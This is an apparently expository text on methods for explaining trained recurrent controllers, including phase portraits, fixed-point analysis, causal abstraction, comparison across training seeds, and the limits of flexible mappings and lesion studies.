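The networks used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have gates like an LSTM but no separate cell state, so the units' activities are the complete state. Ji-An and colleagues adjusted the weights to maximise the probability of the subject's actual choices. A network of one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with two to ten in a typical psychological model, so overfitting was a danger. They therefore scored every model on blocks of trials they had not used to train it or choose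 its settings.

The networks predicted the animals' choices better than more than 30 standard models and their variants. Two units were enough in the simpler tasks, and four in a version of the two-stage task whose layout also changed. People were harder to describe, and the best networks for them had 5 to 20 units. The networks also need a lot of data. In animals, they outperformed the standard models only with 500 to 3,000 trials per subject, but each person had done 150 to 200 trials. The researchers solved this by training one larger network on everyone's data and then training a small network to copy its predictions for each person.

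A phase portrait shows the dynamics of a one-unit network. The horizontal axis is the current preference, L, expressed as the log odds of action 1 against action 2, and the vertical axis is the change in L by the next trial. Each combination of action and reward has its own curve. A curve crosses zero at a fixed point, the preference that the subject would approach if the same action and reward kept recurring. The point is stable if the curve's slope there is between −2 and 0.

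For example, a simple learner with current preference L might change that preference by 0.3 × (2 − L) after a reward for action 1. The change is 0.9 when L is −1 and 0.3 when L is 1, and the fixed point is L = 2. Plotted against L, the change is a straight line with a slope of −0.3, the negative of the learning rate. A curved line would mean that the learning rate depends on the current preference.

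The portraits of two standard strategies look quite different. A value learner estimates how much each action pays, while a Bayesian learner estimates the probability that each option is currently the good one:

| | Value learner | Bayesian learner |
|---|---|---|
| After no reward | Moves towards indifference | Moves as if the other option had paid off |
| After a reward for an option it strongly disfavours | Changes a lot | Changes little |
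| Stable preferences | Either action, or indifference | Either action |

The monkeys' networks looked more like value learners, with some differences. The curves in one monkey's portrait bent, so its learning rate was not constant. Its tendency to repeat a choice also varied with the strength of its preference, and its stable preference after rewards was stronger for one option than for the other.

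The two-unit network for this monkey had one axis for each option. Unexpectedly, after an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen option moved towards that of the other. Suppose the chosen option has a value of 0.8 and the other 0.4, and each failure closes a quarter of the remaining gap. The chosen value falls to 0.7, then 0.625, and never drops below 0.4. A run of failures can therefore make this animal indifferent but can't make it prefer the alternative, whereas a value that decayed towards zero would eventually fall below 0.4. When Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to an ordinary value-learning model, it predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the network did.

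In the two-stage task, the networks of several rats and mice showed another pattern that the standard models lacked. A reward that followed an unusual transition left the animal indifferent between the actions, whereas the models predicted a stronger preference for one of them. Animals that showed this pattern more strongly tended to perform better.

For networks with more units, the researchers fitted a separate linear equation for each kind of outcome to predict the change in each preference from all the current preferences. The table of coefficients is much like a Jacobian, except that it describes the network's average behaviour over the states it visits rather than its behaviour near one fixed point.

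Fitting a strategy back into a conventional model is a good check that the portrait reflects something real in the choices. The fixed point for endless reward is less trustworthy than other parts of the portrait because it is largely an extrapolation. When the better option is rewarded 70% of the time, ten choices of it in a row are all rewarded less than 3% of the time. The fitted units also need not resemble anything in the animal's brain, since many different circuits could produce the same choices.

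### The same analysis on an agent trained by reward

Ji-An and colleagues also used reward to train 48-unit LSTM agents on the two-stage task. The agents earned an average of 0.64 rewards per trial, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.68 for an agent told the correct action. Their phase portrait looked like that of a Bayesian learner, whereas earlier work had interpreted the choices of such agents as a sign that they calculate each action's value from a model of where it leads.

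The trained agent's dynamics did not exactly match the Bayesian learner's. In the Bayesian learner, the current preference and the outcome fully determine how the preference changes. In the trained agent, the same preference and outcome led to a range of changes, because the agent's memory also kept traces of earlier inputs. The log odds are therefore only part of the agent's state, and the portrait describes its policy without showing which units carry it. To find them, we would have to search the LSTM's full 96-dimensional state space for the directions along which the preference moves.

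### Memory held in behaviour

So far, the input has been constant or one of a few possible outcomes. The analysis must cover more when agents use their own movements as memory. *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues, 2019) gives a clear example.

The agent looked at a simulated screen and moved its gaze in small steps. A "Ready" cue flashed, and a "Set" cue followed 167 to 1,667 milliseconds later. The agent then had to wait the same length of time before moving its gaze onto a target, and it earned a reward if the two intervals were close enough. Some agents had a layer of 128 LSTM units, and others had a layer without recurrence.

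The recurrent agents were almost perfectly accurate, even on intervals not used in training. Deverett and colleagues summarised the cell states by their first principal component, the weighted sum of units that captures the most variation. This component rose steadily between the two cues, then fell back to its starting value over the same length of time, so the network had developed a counter that ran up and then down. This evidence is correlational, and we can't tell from the ramp which units the agent relies on. Agents whose LSTM weights stayed at their random starting values learned the task equally well, so the rest of the network can learn to tell time from the activity of an untrained LSTM.

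The agents without recurrence also learned, but more slowly and less accurately. They tended to make short intervals too long and long ones too short. Since they had no memory inside the network, they kept time by moving their gaze. After the "Ready" cue, the gaze followed much the same path on every trial. When the "Set" cue appeared, it switched to another path, which led to the target. The longer the first interval, the further the gaze had travelled and the longer it then took to reach the target. The paper calls this autostigmergy, after stigmergy, in which animals coordinate by leaving traces in their surroundings.

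A simplified version shows how this can work without any memory. A screen is divided into squares, with the target at the left end of the bottom row. After "Ready", the gaze moves right along the top row, one square per step. At "Set", it drops to the bottom row and moves left at the same speed. If "Set" comes after 30 steps, the gaze needs about 30 more to reach the target. The gaze's column stores the time that has passed, and its row stores whether "Set" has appeared. The network only has to learn "on the top row, go right" and "on the bottom row, go left".

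This network has no state of its own, so a search for fixed points has to include the position of the gaze in the state space. Even in the recurrent agents, the gaze moved steadily towards the target during the second interval, so its position may have held part of the count. We could test this by moving the gaze halfway through an interval. An agent that counts internally should still respond at about the right time, apart from any delay from extra distance to the target, while one that counts with its gaze should respond early or late by an amount that depends on the new position.

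Body and network can also share a stable pattern of activity. *From Data-Fitting to Discovery* examined a simulated four-legged robot trained to walk by reinforcement learning, with 128 LSTM units in the actor. During steady walking, the cell states followed a closed loop once per stride. After a sudden push, they returned to the loop within one or two strides, as expected if the loop is stable. But the body was also regaining its gait and sending signals to the network, so the recovery may depend on the body as much as on the recurrent weights. Disturbing only the cell states would help separate the two effects. The 2026 experiment in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* came closer to this by starting agents with a stored hidden state, which changed the network's state but not the environment.

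### An agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds

The most thorough analysis of a decision in a closed loop is Beer's (2003) *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*. The agent moved left and right along the floor while objects fell towards it, and had to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Its controller had 14 neurons: seven sensors, five interneurons and two motor neurons. Each sensor measured the distance to the object along one line of sight. An evolutionary algorithm set the weights, and the best agent scored 97% on 10,000 random trials.

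Each neuron followed the equation

τ ds/dt = −s + (weighted input from other neurons) + (sensory input)

The neuron's state s moves towards a target set by its inputs, and the time constant τ determines how slowly it moves. The network's state therefore always lags behind the current sensor input.

The agent first centred itself under the object, then swept back and forth beneath it, and eventually either stopped there or moved away. It relied mainly on width, catching objects narrower than about 33 units whatever their shape. The circles were 30 units across and the diamonds 42.

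To explain this, Beer held the object still at each point in the agent's field of view and calculated the network's fixed points there. He then mapped the sideways speed that each fixed point would produce. In some regions the agent would move towards the object, in others it would move away, and in a region near the middle it would come to rest. Some places had more than one stable fixed point, and there the agent's speed would depend on what had happened before.

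When a circle falls, the agent keeps moving towards it, overshoots because its neurons lag, and turns back. After several sweeps, the circle enters the central region while the agent is moving slowly enough to stop. A diamond touches more of the lines of sight, which enlarges the regions of avoidance, so the agent moves away before it can settle. When Beer reduced the overshoot by making the interneurons respond faster, the agent became much worse at telling the objects apart.

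The map also explained a strange error. The agent caught some diamonds about 40 units wide but avoided slightly narrower or wider ones. According to the analysis, it was coming to rest one sweep earlier than it did with circles. If so, it should catch even wider diamonds on still earlier sweeps. Beer calculated the widths at which these new catches should begin and found them close to the predictions, with one group starting at about 48 units and another at about 59. Evolution had never exposed the agent to such objects, so the match is strong evidence for the explanation.

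The agent's behaviour depends on both the fixed points and the state its neurons are in when the object arrives. Beer compared four trials in which the object entered the central region, where the only fixed point corresponds to standing still. The agent stopped in two, one with a circle and one with a diamond. In the other two it passed through, because the object left the region before the network had settled.

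He then traced the stop to particular neurons. One interneuron drives the sweep in one direction, and on the final sweep under a circle another interneuron switches the first off early. Cutting the connection between them just as the circle entered the central region made the agent sweep past the circle and avoid it. This is a much more specific test than a permanent cut, which would also have disturbed the earlier sweeps.

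### When the agent decides

To find out when the agent commits to a decision, Beer swapped the circle for a diamond, or the reverse, at different moments during the fall. He counted the agent as committed if it still treated the object as the original shape. With circles, the agent was uncommitted while it centred itself, largely committed during the first sweep, and uncommitted again during later sweeps except when it changed direction. The response became stable only near the end. Beer concluded that it makes little sense to say the agent has decided before it has almost finished acting.

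This depends on what we count as a decision. The agent and its world contain no noise, so the object's shape and starting position determine the outcome from the beginning. The swaps instead measure how long new evidence can still change the outcome. An agent could clearly prefer to catch the object and still respond sensibly when it turns into a diamond. Clark (2004), in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, makes a similar objection. People often make a firm decision and later change it, and we don't usually say that the first decision never happened.

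The result may also be particular to one agent. In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, a student paper without peer review, Fitzpatrick evolved new agents using an earlier description of the same task. In the agent he analysed, swapping the shape had an effect only up to a certain time. He also gave each of the five interneurons a brief "kick" at different moments while a diamond fell. Kicks to three of them had little effect at any time, but kicks to the other two could make the agent catch the diamond, though only during a limited period that roughly matched the one in which swapping shapes had an effect.

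So the same task and the same kind of network can produce an agent that decides within a fairly definite period. But the kicks don't show that the two interneurons encode the object's width. If the network's state is close to the boundary between catching and avoiding, any push in the right direction will take it across. Fitzpatrick found that the activity of all five interneurons correlated with width, so correlation didn't distinguish those two from the others either.

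### Whether dynamics can replace representations

Beer used his agent to question whether we need to talk about representations, internal states that stand in for things in the world. He found no neuron that detected circles or corners, and no sign that any combination of interneurons stood for width. The interneurons were active at several points in both kinds of trial, and he described their role by how they changed the agent's movement and its response to later input. An agent with any internal state can respond differently to the same stimulus at different times, so this doesn't prove that it has representations. He argued that if we call every internal state that correlates with something a representation, the claim that minds work by using them loses its content.

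Clark accepts the analysis but doubts that it will extend to agents that can judge as well as act. He imagines a child playing a video game version of the same task. The child may move the wrong way, know at once that it is a mistake, and be unable to stop. Clark suggests that to describe this, we may have to say that one internal process represents the right move while another controls the hand. Beer's agent can't show this mismatch between knowledge and action, because the same few neurons produce everything it does and its movement is the only evidence of its judgement.

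Part of this dispute is about evidence. The 2003 paper reports no decoder fitted to the interneurons together, so it gives only weak grounds for saying that their joint activity doesn't carry the object's width. We could fit a decoder at each moment of the fall, then insert the pattern for a narrow object while a wide one is falling. If the agent caught the wide object, and didn't catch it when we inserted patterns from other wide objects, we could reasonably say that the activity represents width, at least in the modest sense that it carries the information and the agent uses it.

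Beer could still reply that this adds nothing to the equations, which had already predicted the new catches and the effect of the cut connection without reference to what the neurons represented. That reply is convincing for his agent, but Clark's case needs a different agent, with a second output trained to report the shape while the motors do the catching. If the report were sometimes right when the movement was wrong, an account of the movement alone would omit the agent's correct identification of the shape.

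## Checking the explanation on other networks and against rival explanations

Beer and Fitzpatrick evolved agents for the same task with the same kind of network, yet the agents committed to their decisions in different ways. An explanation that fits one trained controller may therefore fail on another. It may also fit no better than a rival explanation, or come from a method that gives convincing results for almost any system. To check for these problems, we can train more networks, test rival explanations on the same interventions, and try the method on a system whose workings we already know.

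### What recurs when we train again

Two networks can look different just because their units are numbered differently. Suppose unit 1 accumulates evidence and unit 2 relays it in one network, and the roles are swapped in another. In both networks, the accumulating unit connects to itself and to the relaying unit with weight 1, and the other two recurrent weights are 0. All four entries of the weight matrices differ, but the networks are identical once we renumber the units.

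Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, therefore compared weights only after renumbering the units to bring the two networks as close together as possible. To compare dynamics, they fitted a linear rule that predicts each network's next state, then measured how much the rules differed after the rotation that best aligned them. To compare behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials or of the delay within them and measured how much the networks' errors varied. They trained 3,400 simple recurrent networks on four laboratory-style tasks, with 50 seeds for each condition.

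The networks became more or less alike depending on the task and the training:

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

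Feature learning is the extent to which training changes a network's internal activity, rather than using the activity its random initial weights already produce. The result for size holds when feature learning is held fixed. Ordinary training tends to change activity less in larger networks, which can make their dynamics less alike.

On a hard task, then, an explanation based on dynamics is more likely to carry over to another seed than one based on particular connections. For example, *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (2026) removed couplings between patterns of activity in 64-unit networks, with three seeds for each of three tasks, and found no coupling that was safe to remove in every case.

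*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence that dynamics recur across networks. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using 96 combinations of unit type, activation function, size and weight penalty, with 30 seeds each. In one task, the network had to remember the latest signal, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. The networks typically stored the eight possible combinations as eight stable fixed points, with unstable points between them. This arrangement was much the same for simple units, LSTMs and GRUs, although the shape of the activity around it differed. But the comparison left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which were under 10% of the total but the most likely to have a different arrangement.

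In another task, the networks had to add up whichever of two noisy inputs a cue indicated and ignore the other. Networks of every type stored the running total along an approximate line of fixed points. Simple networks used a single combination of units for this, while LSTMs and GRUs used many. Someone looking for the units that integrate would therefore get different answers from networks with essentially the same strategy.

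Other tasks allow more varied solutions. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, trained 400 networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three tasks, including the "Ready–Set" timing task that Deverett and colleagues also used. In some networks, "Ready" started the activity along a path that ended in a response, and "Set" moved it to a point on that path from which it reached the end at the right time. Other networks used a separate path after "Set". Both kinds were accurate on the trained intervals of 20 to 50 steps. When "Set" came much later than in training, a network of the first kind reached the end of its path and responded too early.

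Turner and colleagues think their results differ from those of Maheswaranathan and colleagues partly because of the tasks and partly because they tested inputs outside the training range. Such tests are worth running on every seed, because networks that behave identically in training may still use different mechanisms.

All these networks learned by supervision. Kononov and colleagues compared supervised training with reward training by PPO on a task in which the network had to judge one of two noisy inputs and ignore the other. They held the stimulus constant for a long time to see whether the activity settled. Supervised networks mostly reached a fixed point. Reward-trained networks often kept oscillating, especially when the evidence was weak or when training started from a wider range of weights. The starting range made little difference to the supervised networks. PPO differs from supervised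 training in more than its use of reward, so we can't say which difference matters, but a mechanism common in supervised networks may not be common in controllers trained by reward.

### When every seed agrees

Networks trained from different seeds may agree because the training method favors one solution, not because the task requires it. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 networks to add up one of two inputs, using ten seeds at each of four initial weight scales. All 40 developed the usual lines of fixed points. Qian and Pehlevan then trained another network with a penalty if its activity could be used to predict that of an earlier network. This network solved the task with oscillations instead of storing the total along a line of fixed points.

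This means the agreement among the original 40 networks is poor evidence that other systems, such as animals, must solve the task the same way, though it doesn't make the explanation of those networks wrong.

The preferred solution also depends on what training penalises. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) studied linear networks that had to reproduce a number after a delay. Penalising large weights favoured a single pattern of activity that persisted through the delay, while penalising activity favoured a chain of patterns, each passing an amplified signal to the next.

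A made-up chain of three units shows why. The signal starts at 1/9 in unit 1, triples when it passes to unit 2, and triples again when it passes to unit 3, where the output reads a value of 1 at the third step. The squared activities add up to 1.12, compared with 3 for a single unit that holds the value 1 for all three steps. But the chain needs larger weights, and noise that enters unit 1 at the start is nine times larger at the output.

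Unit 3 varies most in this chain, but changing its activity at the first step has no effect, because that activity is gone before the output reads it. Adding 0.1 to unit 1 at the same step changes the output by 0.9. Qian and Pehlevan found the same separation between large activity and large influence in their activity-efficient networks. We should therefore check a new seed's less active units before concluding that it lacks a mechanism.

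Some parts of a mechanism may recur across training runs while others don't. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found several internal structures in networks trained on the same task, but the group of units that produced one of the rhythms stayed relatively independent of the others in most runs. The number of runs limits how confidently we can say that a mechanism recurs. If a fraction p of all training runs produces a mechanism, the chance that n runs all produce it is pⁿ. A reasonable lower limit for p is the value that makes this chance 5%. That limit is 37% for three runs and 74% for ten. It is 47% for the four further Sokoban runs in which Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and kernels.

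### Causal abstraction

An explanation of a controller usually claims that the network carries out some simpler algorithm. Causal abstraction makes this claim precise by matching each variable in the algorithm to part of the network's activity. If the match is right, changing the variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network should produce the same answer. The usual test is called an interchange intervention:

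1. Run the algorithm and the network on trials A and B.
2. In the algorithm, replace the variable's value on trial A with its value from trial B, and work out the answer.
3. In the network, copy the matching activity from trial B into trial A, and let the network answer.
4. Check whether the two answers agree.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. The procedure is the insertion test described earlier, with the algorithm used to predict the result of each swap.

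The test can distinguish between rival explanations of how a network does the dot task. Suppose the first half of trial B contains samples of 2, −1 and −1.4, and the second half of trial A adds up to 0.1 without any large sample. Halfway through trial B, an integrator has stored the total, −0.4, while an extrema detector with a threshold of 1.5 has stored "right", because the first sample exceeded the threshold. If we copy the stored state into trial A at the halfway point, the integrator ends with −0.3 and goes left, while the extrema detector goes right.

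If we run this swap with the whole hidden state, we don't have to decide which activity matches which variable. But to claim that particular units store the total, we need a mapping from activity to variables. The identity mapping uses the units as they are, a linear mapping uses weighted sums of them, and a non-linear mapping can combine them in any way, as long as we can reverse it to turn an edited variable back into activity.

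### Why a flexible mapping can fit almost anything

With no limit on the mapping, the test becomes almost meaningless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that some mapping will match any algorithm to any network, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be counted, as sentences or digital images can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
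3. In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Intuitively, if every input produces its own pattern of activity, a flexible mapping can identify the input from the pattern. It can then compute the answer the algorithm would give after the swap and set the activity so that the network gives that answer. Because the mapping carries out the algorithm, the network only has to keep the inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer.

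A recurrent controller may break the second assumption. If its forget gates erase the early evidence completely, two trials that differ only in that evidence reach the same state, and no mapping can recover the difference. But a flexible mapping could still recover it from a trace too faint to affect the agent's choice.

The proof shows only that a mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether one could be learned. They adjusted each mapping until the network's answers after the swaps matched the algorithm's as often as possible, then measured accuracy on new swaps. One network had three layers of 16 units and received four lists of numbers. The correct answer was "yes" if the first two lists were equal and the last two were equal, or if neither pair was equal, and "no" otherwise. With linear mappings, algorithms that compute these equalities as intermediate steps fitted the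 early layers much better than the last one. With non-linear mappings, they fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the apparent difference between layers depended on the choice of mapping.

The most flexible mapping also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, which had not learned the task. But for an algorithm that only stores the first list, accuracy stayed near 50% with every mapping. The researchers suggest that their non-linear mapping was too small for that algorithm.

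The results were similar with Pythia, a family of language models. In a sentence where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model has to name Juana. Only the two largest of the four models learned to do this, but non-linear mappings could match an algorithm for the task to all four. The match was perfect when the models still had random weights. In the largest model, a sufficiently flexible mapping was nearly perfect throughout training, while the accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly in step with the model's ability.

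The practical reason to restrict the mapping is that a test can't show how a network does a task if the result is the same before and after the network learns it. But Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal argument for linear mappings, which sometimes scored higher than the network itself. Some networks may also store information non-linearly, and a linear mapping would miss it. Generalisation is another check, because the non-linear mapping failed on test sentences with names that were not in its training data.

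Choosing a mapping is easier for claims about units than it is in general. If we claim that a particular unit stores the total, we have already chosen the identity mapping, and a good score with a more flexible mapping doesn't support the claim. If we claim that a combination of units stores it, we can fit a linear mapping at some coherences and test it at others. We should give the rival algorithm the same kind of mapping and repeat both searches on an untrained controller.

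### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

We may also want to check, without writing out the algorithm again, whether an explanation of one controller applies to another. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test for this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They make many variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, so each variant should still work the same way. They then test whether a variant's activity is closer to that of another variant of the same network or of a variant of the other network. Activity counts as close if a linear transformation can turn one network's activity into the other's.

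If both networks work in the same way, each of these outcomes should occur about half the time. If q is the fraction of comparisons in which the variant from the same network is closer, the score, called congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |2q − 1|

It is 1 when q is 50%, 0.8 when q is 60%, and 0 when q is 100%.

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. They designed six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four that sorted the list and two that relied on counting. They built each algorithm into a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, so an intermediate score may mean that two algorithms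 are related but not the same.

They then compared Pythia with GPT-2, another family of language models, on naming the right person. Earlier studies had found that Pythia models share one mechanism for this task and GPT-2 models share a different one. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

These results are promising, but every experiment used Transformers. Recurrent networks may be harder to compare, because Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that a related similarity score can depend more on the activation function than on what a network has learned. On one task, trained and untrained ReLU networks were closer to each other than either group was to trained tanh networks. A low congruity score between two recurrent controllers might therefore reflect their different activation functions. We also have to do much of the analysis before we can use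 the method, because it requires us to know which parts of each network don't matter.

### Trying the methods on a known machine

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulated MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles. Engineers understand this chip completely, and the simulation gave access to each of its 3,510 transistors. The study treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

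"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" tested a simulated chip by disabling each transistor in turn and checking whether each of three games would still start. Disabling 1,565 of the transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected one or two games. Even a transistor that stops only Donkey Kong carries out a simple operation, such as a step in adding two numbers, that any program can use, so it would be wrong to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor".

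Tuning curves were also misleading. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, as a visual neuron's might, but none of them had a direct role in setting that brightness.

Jonas and Kording accept that brains and microprocessors differ greatly, including in how they arose and how much they do in parallel, and warn against generalising too freely. But they argue that the methods should still have revealed more about the microprocessor, which is simpler in many ways. The lesion results also partly support the methods, because they correctly show that Donkey Kong can't start without certain transistors. The mistake is to conclude that those transistors exist for Donkey Kong. Testing more games would probably undermine that conclusion, because other programs would need the same operations.

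A unit devoted to one decision is somewhat more plausible in a trained controller than in the chip, because training shapes the controller's units for a particular task, while the chip was designed to run any program. But a controller that performs several tasks can reuse the same units, so we should test a unit on every task before naming it after one.

We can also build a known controller closer to the one we want to study. For the dot task, we could hide an accumulator, a relay, a copy and a constant unit among a hundred random units, and ask a colleague who doesn't know which is which to find them. If the colleague's method ranks the copy above the relay, or misses the constant unit when used to find the units that affect the choice, we need to fix it before we use it on a trained network. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues tested their algorithm in a similar way on their hand-built network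 of ten neurons.

### What to report

Someone repeating an analysis needs to know more than the task, the network and the main result:

- Seeds: how many training runs the researchers started, how many learned the task, how many showed the mechanism, and how they chose the one they studied in detail. The full training settings, including every reward and penalty, belong here too.
- Unit selection: the rule for choosing units, how many units the researchers tested, and which trials they used to choose units and which to test them. For an LSTM, they should say whether they recorded the hidden state or the cell state.
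- Baselines: the same scores for untrained networks, mismatched episodes and random groups of units of the same size.
- Intervention values: what replaced the unit's activity, for which steps, and how the new value compares with the unit's normal range. If the researchers used a mapping, they should give its type and its score on an untrained network.
- Failed predictions: what the explanation predicted before each test, and every test it failed. This includes seeds without the mechanism and networks left out of the analysis, such as those that Lang and colleagues excluded.
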